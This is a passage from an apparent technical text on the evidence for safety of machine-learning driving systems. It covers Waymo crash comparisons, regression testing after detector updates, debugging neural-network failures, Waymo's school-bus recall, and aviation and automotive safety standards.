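Driverless fleets now supply direct evidence. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In its published figures, the company compares its crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
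|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo also reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. The first row of the table is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. Even with so few crashes, the usual 95% interval for a count of three gives a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%, if the figure for human drivers is right.

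To estimate the human figure, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also assumed that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records, because people don't report every crash. Without this adjustment, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

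*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, used a different method and found a smaller but still large difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. One of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. Waymo's rate of pedestrian crashes was therefore a quarter of the human rate, but the interval for that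 ratio runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so this data set alone doesn't establish an advantage for pedestrians.

### Objections to the comparison

Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured how this affects injury rates across all companies that file reports. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The similar reduction in airbag crashes supports this and suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall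 difference.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues stress that outperforming this benchmark doesn't make a system safe. Others prefer to compare robotaxis with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) disputes this.

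There is still little data on deaths. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo needs about a billion miles to show how it compares on fatalities. Waymo also says that it has driven too few miles to give a separate result for deaths. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about one in 50 million miles. Waymo had none in that distance, but average human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. In 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six, and Waymo would have to have zero or one for its rate to be significantly lower.

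Nobody can make the same comparison for most other companies, because Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage. Inconsistent reporting leaves no common measure, as Axios noted in *Autonomous vehicles’ blind spot* (2026). Researchers can compare the types of crash without knowing the mileage, as Jang did, but those comparisons can also mislead. Companies code driverless operation differently, and an obvious filter for the years 2021 to 2024 returns 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also an unreliable sign of severity. In the federal reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other party's in 159, probably because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, even after light damage.

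These statistics describe the whole service on certain streets in a few warm cities. They don't include a separate miss rate for the pedestrian detector, and other sensors or a low speed may have made its errors harmless. They also can't be transferred to SMIRK or another company's car.

### What a software update does to old miles

The rule of three assumes that every test ran on the same system, so, strictly applied, it requires the count to restart from zero after each update. Waymo's total rose from a little over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), to 271.3 million three months later. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for more than 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version.

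Waymo pools the miles of all its versions. It argues that this is the normal way to measure a technology's effect, because dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and says it assesses each new release separately before use. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but the pooled data are a poor guide to the newest version because most of the miles come from older ones.

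Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Waymo would need roughly 13 million miles with the new version to have about an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Its fleet drives that far in just over three weeks. By then the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.70. If the update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes instead, detecting the change would take about 800 million miles, or four years.

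A record of steady improvement doesn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model fitted to past versions can't reflect a bad update until failures occur, even if its earlier predictions were accurate. They think keeping old evidence is easier to justify when an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents, but only as a first approximation, because a retrained detector may make new kinds of mistakes that the subsystem has to catch.

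Tests on recorded images are easier to repeat for a new detector than road miles. Developers can run the detector on 30,000 stored images in less than an hour at SMIRK's rate of 10 images a second, and check whether it misses any pedestrians that the old one found. They can't replay a closed-loop drive in this way.

Companies can also limit the harm a new version can do while they gather evidence about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The company first releases the new version on a small scale, then uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the probability that it will run for a limited further period without failure. Each period without failure justifies a larger one. If a company started with 1% of a fleet like Waymo's, the new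 version would drive about 5,600 miles a day. At that rate, the company could notice an update that makes cars crash every few thousand miles, but it would need more than six years to detect a doubling of injury crashes.

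## Diagnosing, repairing and retesting after a failure

To debug ordinary code, an engineer reproduces the failure, reduces the test to whatever triggers it, finds and corrects the faulty line, and reruns the tests. But suppose a simulated car with automatic emergency braking hits a pedestrian because its detector missed them. Rerunning the same drive may not reproduce the collision, there may be no faulty line to find, and the repair may be a retrained detector that behaves slightly differently on every image.

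### Reducing the failing test

Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, automates the reduction. It removes part of a failing test, runs the rest, and keeps the smaller version if it still fails. Suppose the simulated drive had eight unusual features: rain, dusk, a parked van, a cyclist, an oncoming car, a dark coat, a wet road and a dog. If the collision needs only the dusk and the dark coat, delta debugging would remove the other six.

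1. The algorithm tries each half of the list alone, with ordinary conditions in place of the rest. Neither half causes a collision, because the dusk is in one and the coat in the other.
2. It divides the list into four pairs. No pair causes a collision alone, so it leaves out one pair at a time. Without the van and the cyclist the car still hits the pedestrian, so those two go.
3. It continues with smaller pieces until only the dusk and the coat remain. Removing either one now prevents the collision, so the algorithm stops.

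This judges each candidate by a single run. If the test is flaky, a reduced version that still contains everything needed to trigger the failure may pass by chance, and the algorithm will wrongly conclude that it has removed something essential.

Valle and colleagues adapted the method to such flaky tests. Their algorithm runs the original test 30 times, groups the failures, since the same test can fail in different ways, and works on the largest group. It also runs each reduced test 30 times and accepts it only if the same kind of failure occurs often enough. In their example, a small rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 waypoints. The algorithm discards the last three waypoints and starts the rover at the 9th, then at the 13th, and the rover still leaves the track. When it starts at the 15th, the rover stays on the track, so the algorithm chooses the 14th as the starting point. The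 engineer then has four waypoints to examine instead of 17.

Thirty runs per candidate take a long time, so a faster version tries most reductions with a single run, repeats runs only when necessary, and returns to an earlier solution if a reduction proves wrong. Valle and colleagues tested it on six days of passenger traffic in a lift system and on three rover circuits. The faster version had the lower median time in all nine cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Another version, which looks for stable moments from which to restart the simulation, was not significantly faster than the faster version in any case and was significantly slower in one.

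The reduced tests also reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. On two of the rover circuits, the median reduced test from the faster version failed in every run. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing stretches that add irrelevant randomness. Part of the effect probably comes from the selection itself, because an algorithm that keeps only candidates that fail often will produce tests that fail often. Such tests are useful to an engineer looking for a cause, but their failure rate doesn't estimate how often the original situation leads to failure.

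The reduced test must also remain physically possible. If a simulation of the emergency brake starts 20 m before the pedestrian instead of 200 m, the car has to start at the speed it had at that point in the original test.

Another approach is to look for the smallest change that makes the failure disappear. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) does this for control systems modelled in Simulink, a widely used simulation program. In one example, a car with adaptive cruise control gets within 50 m of the car ahead. The tool finds that the car would have kept its distance if the one ahead had hardly slowed down in the first five seconds. This explains the failure but doesn't repair it, because other drivers will still brake. For the pedestrian brake, rerunning the test with only the coat changed from dark to pale would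 be just as informative.

### Code, data or learned behaviour

Engineers can find out which part of the system failed by replacing the parts one at a time with perfect ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, gave their planner the true positions of the obstacles. If the car still hits the pedestrian with perfect detections, the cause lies in the braking rules, the brakes or the situation itself. If it doesn't, the engineers can prepare the original camera image with a separate, trusted program and give it to the detector. If the detector now finds the pedestrian, the car's own image preparation is at fault.

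If the detector still misses the pedestrian, the engineers check the training data. They may find wrong labels, or hardly any people in dark coats at dusk. If the data contains plenty of such people with correct labels, the engineers mainly suspect the training program or the network's design. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) lists eight symptoms of faulty training and their usual causes. For example, if most of the neurons stay inactive, training may be adjusting the parameters in steps that are too large, or the starting values may be poor. A detector can still miss people in dark coats even if its training shows none of these symptoms.

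A single type of failure may have causes in several parts of a system. Waymo attributed its cars' collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers either to how the system had detected the object or to how it had responded. The company gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety.

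### Suspicious neurons

For ordinary code, engineers can narrow down the search by comparing which lines run in failing tests and which run in passing ones. This is called spectrum-based fault localisation. If a line runs in $f$ of $F$ failing tests and in $p$ of $P$ passing tests, one common score for how suspicious it is, Tarantula, is

$$S = \frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P}$$

A line that runs only in failing tests scores 1, and one that runs equally often in passing and failing tests scores 0.5. In a neural network, nearly all the code runs for every image, so nearly every line would score 0.5. DeepFault, the first tool to apply the idea to neural networks, scores neurons instead of lines. It counts a neuron as "run" if its output exceeds a threshold.

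This works on the tiny network from the discussion of coverage, which compares the brightness $a$ of a figure with the brightness $b$ of the background. The network reports a pedestrian if $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ is above 0.2, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ measure contrast and $h_3$ responds to bright scenes. It passed three tests but missed a white figure ($a$ = 1.0) on a pale background ($b$ = 0.7). It also misses a pale figure ($a$ = 0.7) on a white background ($b$ = 1.0). Both score 0.1.

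| Neuron | Active in failing tests | Active in passing tests | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.60 |
| $h_2$ | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.60 |
| $h_3$ | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.75 |

The score correctly picks out $h_3$, which lowers the result in bright scenes for no good reason.

In a large network, an error usually passes through many neurons. Hashemifar and colleagues therefore trace each output backwards to find the neurons in every layer that contributed most to it, and score whole paths. They then alter images to activate the suspicious path layer by layer. On small images of digits and objects, the best version of their method had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. A version that did not activate the layers in sequence reached 60.61%.

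These rates show that the method is good at producing images that the network gets wrong. They are weak evidence that it finds the cause of the original failures, because a search that alters images to induce errors can succeed through neurons unrelated to those failures. A better test would be to plant a known fault in a network and see whether the method finds it, or to change the suspicious neurons and see whether the failures stop.

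### Grouping failures that share a cause

Engineers can often learn more from what the failing images have in common than from the network's neurons. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the testers have recorded the lighting and clothing for each pedestrian.

| | Pale clothing | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 8 of 400 missed (2%) | 6 of 300 missed (2%) |
| **Dusk** | 5 of 180 missed (3%) | 31 of 120 missed (26%) |

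The detector misses 12% of pedestrians at dusk and 9% of pedestrians in dark clothing. You can see how bad the problem is only by combining the two conditions, because pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk are 12% of the pedestrians but 62% of the misses.

A search through many combinations will also flag some groups as weak when they are not. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 pairs of values, and about 36 of these would look unusual by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Testers therefore need to confirm a suspected group on new images.

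The developers also need to check that they have identified the right cause. In a simulator, they can repeat the 31 missed cases with a pale coat and everything else unchanged, and then with the dark coat in front of a pale wall. If the detector finds the pedestrian both times, the problem is low contrast, not dark clothing, so they should also collect images of pale coats against snow.

When nobody has recorded the conditions, an algorithm can group the failures by their features, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did with misclassified images. The result depends on the algorithm. Valle and colleagues first used K-means, a standard clustering method, which divided the rover's failures into three groups even though the data varied by only about 5 cm, a negligible amount on that track. Another method put them all in one group. Engineers may work on the same problem three times if an algorithm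 splits it into three groups, or fix one problem and assume they have fixed them all if it merges different ones.

### Retraining, editing weights or restricting use

Once developers know the detector fails on people in dark clothing at dusk, the obvious repair is to collect more images of such people and retrain. This directly addresses the lack of data, and may also make the detector better at detecting people who were not in its training images. But it takes time, and as Aghababaeyan and colleagues' retraining experiment showed, it may fix only some of these failures and also change the detector's output on other images.

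Editing a few weights directly may allow a more local repair. Hashemifar and colleagues describe several tools for this, including Arachne, which chooses weights by their influence on both the error and the network's output. However, an edit can pass every test and still introduce a new error, as the tiny network shows. Setting the weight of $h_3$ to zero repairs both failures and makes the network correct for every possible input. Raising the weights of $h_1$ and $h_2$ from 1 to 1.5 also repairs both, because the score rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Both edits pass all five tests, but after the second, a figure of brightness 0.6 on a background of 0.45 scores 0.225, so the network reports a pedestrian where the contrast is too low to count as one. Inspecting the weights is enough to identify the better edit in this three-neuron network, but not in SMIRK, which has 7.5 million parameters.

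Developers can also leave the detector unchanged and add logic around it, such as a rule that lowers the confidence threshold at dusk. The detector's own output stays the same, and they can test the new rule with conventional methods. The system's behaviour can still get worse, because a lower threshold means more ghost braking. Similarly, SMIRK's anomaly detector cut false detections but also rejected real pedestrians.

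The fastest repair is often to restrict the ODD to exclude the conditions where the system fails. Waymo has done this twice in 2026. In one case, its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to an NHTSA notice, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by 20 April, before it had a final remedy. In the other, its software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, according to an NHTSA notice.

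Restricting the operating conditions loses the company some business, but it cannot make the detector worse in the conditions that remain. The system must be able to recognise the excluded condition, which is easy for a freeway and harder for a flood. Restrictions also suit a taxi company, which can keep its cars off certain roads, better than they suit an emergency brake. A brake that switches itself off at dusk no longer helps the driver when pedestrians are hard to see.

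### What a better average can hide

After a repair, engineers test again to see whether it worked and whether it broke anything else. A case that worked before an update and fails after it is a regression. For ordinary code, engineers can save time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. If a programmer changes the four-second rule, only the tests that run this rule can give a new result, and a tool can list them automatically. Retraining may change every parameter in a model, and the model uses all of them to process each image, so the same method would select every test.

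Rerunning every test after an update is the only safe option, because a better average does not rule out regressions. Suppose the old detector fails in 50 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 40, so that accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. If all 40 are old failures, the update fixed ten cases and broke none. At worst, it fixed all 50 old failures and introduced 40 new ones, making 4% of all cases worse.

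Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such cases negative flips and define their rate over $N$ test images as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{old model right and new model wrong on image } i\big)$$

Positive flips, the opposite of negative flips, are cases that the update fixed. Yan and colleagues found negative flips even when they changed only the random starting values. Two copies of a large image classifier had the same accuracy, 78.3%, but differed on 10.4% of the images. When they replaced AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate successor, the classifications of about 3% of the images still changed from right to wrong.

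To reduce negative flips, they add a penalty to the training of the new network whenever its outputs differ from those of the old one. For each training image, the penalty is

$$\big[\alpha + \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{old model right})\big] \times D(\text{new outputs}, \text{old outputs})$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the outputs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen weights. The term with $\beta$ makes the new network imitate the old one most closely where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, in which many networks answer together and the system averages their outputs. The table shows their results for a smaller network and large photographs. The rate of positive flips follows from the other columns.

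| Method | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Penalty for differing from the old network | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

The penalty removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips with hardly any loss of accuracy. It also removed two thirds of the positive flips, so it mostly made the new network more like the old one. That did no harm in this experiment, where the data stayed the same and there was nothing to repair. A team that wants the detector to behave differently on dark coats at dusk has to check that the penalty doesn't also preserve the old weakness. The ensembles need about 16 times as many parameters, and Yan and colleagues consider them impractical for large-scale use.

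These figures also give a rough idea of where the detector might fall between its best and worst cases. If the errors of the two networks were independent, plain retraining would have produced negative flips on about 21% of the images. The actual rate, 6.44%, is roughly 30% of that. If the same ratio held for the detector that improves from 95% to 96%, the update would break about 12 of the 1,000 cases and fix about 22. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the detectors were equally good, so the test would not establish that the new one is better on average, but it would still identify 12 situations in which the car has become less safe.

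Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal every regression. For example, the old and new detectors may both find a pedestrian in the original image, but only the old one may still find the pedestrian after a small, deliberate change to the image. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to such losses of robustness. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents another way to reduce negative flips.

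### Retesting the whole car

Repeating every test of the detector alone on stored images takes only a few hours. Developers can also use differential testing to compare the old and new versions on unlabelled recordings.

Closed-loop tests are slow, and flaky simulations make regressions harder to detect. If a scenario ended in a collision in 10% of runs before an update and 30% after it, testers need about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They can't do this for thousands of scenarios, so they have to select which ones to rerun.

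*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes how to save time by training a model on earlier results and skipping the simulations it predicts will pass. This is useful for finding more failures of a known kind. It is riskier after an update, because a regression is a failure in a case that the old version passed, and a model trained on the old version's results will tend to skip that case.

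For the emergency brake, testers could start with the scenarios it once failed, those where the old version barely stopped in time, and those where the new detector's output on the recorded images differs from the old one's. They should add a random sample of the rest, because small changes in output can add up over a drive, as they did for the steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested.

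### Waymo's school-bus recall

In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to pass school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, although US traffic law requires drivers to wait. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*ODI Resume*, 2025), and in December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature makes its cars move on if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature that misbehaved had not changed, so tests of the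 new prediction method alone could easily have missed the regression, even if they showed better predictions on average.

The first case that Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. They changed the software so that waiting for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions related to the fault and 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November.

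The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five more violations between 5 and 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but that can't explain the later ones. A district police officer told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo refused to pause its service when children travel. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, cited 19 documented incidents and asked the company whether it planned to pause service at those times.

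In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo collected data there, apparently to help its cars recognise school buses. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district had counted 24 in all. Four hours was too short to show that the cars handled school buses reliably, since even 200 passes without a mistake would show only that a car fails less than about 1.5% of the time.

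At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this. An engineer who grouped failures by what the car did would have put this one with those the update was meant to fix.

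In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that the recall report explains even the earlier incidents. The report describes cars that were stopping or had stopped, but many videos show cars that did not visibly stop or slow down. He argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain (ODD), for example by avoiding bus routes at school times, until it had a proven fix. Waymo told an Austin television station that its performance had improved materially since the update and that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The low crash rate is relevant to whether the service as a whole prevents injuries, but it is not evidence of whether the repair worked.

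The counts in Austin give Waymo's claim of improvement some support. The district had recorded 19 violations by the time of its letter and five more by mid-January, although those weeks included the Christmas holidays. But the repair was incomplete. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after 17 November 2025. This shows that the problem persisted, but not that it got worse, because the count may cover up to a year after the update and only about two months before it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are under investigation and mentions six further violations in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

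St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus is much less likely to be cited in cities whose buses, unlike Austin's, have no cameras.

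## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

Before a company releases a detector, or a repaired version of one, someone has to decide whether it has been tested enough. For ordinary code, safety standards settle much of this in advance by requiring more thorough testing where a failure would do more harm. These standards don't fit trained components well, so regulators and industry committees are extending them.

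### How conventional standards tie testing to risk

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect determines the software's assurance level, which determines the code coverage the tests must reach.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
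| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Statements |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Developers also have to meet objectives for requirements, reviews, tests and records, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure code coverage. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this check loses its value for a neural network.

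The corresponding standard for cars is ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Ghost braking gets a worse score than a missed pedestrian on the third rating because the driver can do less about it. The three ratings combine into a level from A to D, where D is the most demanding (in aviation, A is). The standard's tables grade each method for each level. For example, the standard highly recommends branch coverage from level B upwards, but MC/DC only at level D.

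In a 2017 analysis of ISO 26262, Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the standard's software methods do not fit a trained component. Many methods assume that a person wrote the program. A ban on recursive functions, for instance, doesn't help assess a model with 7.5 million parameters. Testing against requirements, injecting faults and measuring memory use still apply. The percentage counts every method equally, so the remaining 60% of methods don't necessarily provide 60% of the assurance. All the methods still apply to the ordinary code around the trained component.

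### A second V for learning

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through unit, integration and system tests, so each design step has a matching test. The European regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which turns the drawing into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps. For the pedestrian detector, they would look like this:

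1. Derive the detector's requirements from those of the whole brake.
2. Collect and label the training, validation and test data that these requirements call for.
3. Before training, choose the measures of success, the candidate architectures and the training software.
4. Train candidates and use the validation data to pick the best.
5. Evaluate that one model on the test data, and pass its typical failures on to the engineers who assess the safety of the brake.
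6. Convert the model so that it runs on the car's own computer.
7. Test the converted model for accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. Have the data and the training checked independently, to confirm that the developers used the data correctly and that it matches the requirements.
9. Test the whole brake against its requirements.

Steps 6 and 7 are included because the network that runs in the vehicle usually differs slightly from the one developers trained. To make the network faster, engineers may store its parameters with less precision, which slightly changes its outputs. A pedestrian who scored 0.450 before the conversion might score 0.446 after it, below SMIRK's threshold of 0.448. The results from step 5 would not reveal this.

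According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for a numerical bound on how well the model will perform on new inputs, and for evidence that the model tolerates small disturbances and unusual conditions. One aim of the MLEAP project was to find practical ways to establish such bounds.

This guidance is not yet law. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for rules, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that it includes both supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which doesn't. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March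 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent.

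### An aviation standard that stops at level C

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications rather than general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its suggestions. Collins chose a function at level D. It documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

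Both regulators are also involved in a joint standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE calls ARP6983. The seventh draft, presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first edition to supervised learning and to models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for anything above level C on the aviation scale, so it would not cover a detector whose errors could kill someone, which would belong at level B or A.

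The committee has struggled to finish even this limited version. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Standards for learned functions in cars

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but SMIRK's detector can miss a half-visible pedestrian without malfunctioning. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testers have to show that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios acceptably and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is low enough. Half-visible pedestrians became a known hazard once Borg and colleagues had scored them separately, but there may still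 be unknown hazards, such as a pedestrian with an umbrella.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers safety requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for an overall safety argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers begin the argument and the requirements before they collect data or train a model. The tests then have to supply the evidence for the argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the process for a trained object detector, so it is a useful example for the emergency brake.

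*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues found the same difficult step missing from proposed safety cases. Without this calculation, a team can follow the specification carefully and still test against an arbitrary limit, such as SMIRK's 93%.

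ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in final form in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies general software-testing standards to AI and is not specific to vehicles. It requires testers to identify a system's risks first and then choose methods that address them. For the brake, testers would check the data if labels might be wrong and run timing tests on the car's computer if responses might be slow.

### The UN regulation on driverless cars

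On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulators are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, and must monitor and report on their vehicles after release.

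Two international agreements now contain the same technical rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the 1958 agreement's version as UN Regulation 185. Members of that agreement, including the EU countries, Japan and Britain, recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

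In early December 2026, Regulation 185 has been adopted but is probably not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after adoption, but the secretary of the responsible working party gave January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date is more plausible because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

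According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests. They don't cover systems that only assist a driver, such as the emergency brake. An older regulation, number 152, covers such brakes and prescribes specific track tests with a dummy pedestrian.

### A safety case for the emergency brake

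No single test shows that the brake is safe, because image scores don't cover the tyres and braking tests don't cover people in dark coats. A safety case combines such partial evidence into one argument. Developers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many draw this argument in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that connects claims, assumptions and evidence.

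For the brake, the top claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. Part of the argument underneath could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a pedestrian in three consecutive images before the distance falls below 19 m | Results on independent recordings of whole approaches, scored separately for each kind of pedestrian, light and weather | A kind of pedestrian missing from both the training and the test data |
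| The car's computer processes 10 images a second | Hardware-in-the-loop timing tests | Another program that slows the computer down |
| The car stops within 19 m from 50 km/h | Measurements on a dry track | A wet road or worn tyres |
| Ghost braking stays below the permitted rate | Long road recordings and simulations without a collision risk | An object that appears in neither |

The structure shows how the claims depend on each other. If the second claim fails because the computer is too slow, the first may fail too, even though the detector's score on each image stays the same.

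An argument that depends on every one of many claims is also less certain than any single claim. If assessors are 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 × 5% = 20%, so their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. With ten claims, it could be as low as 50%.

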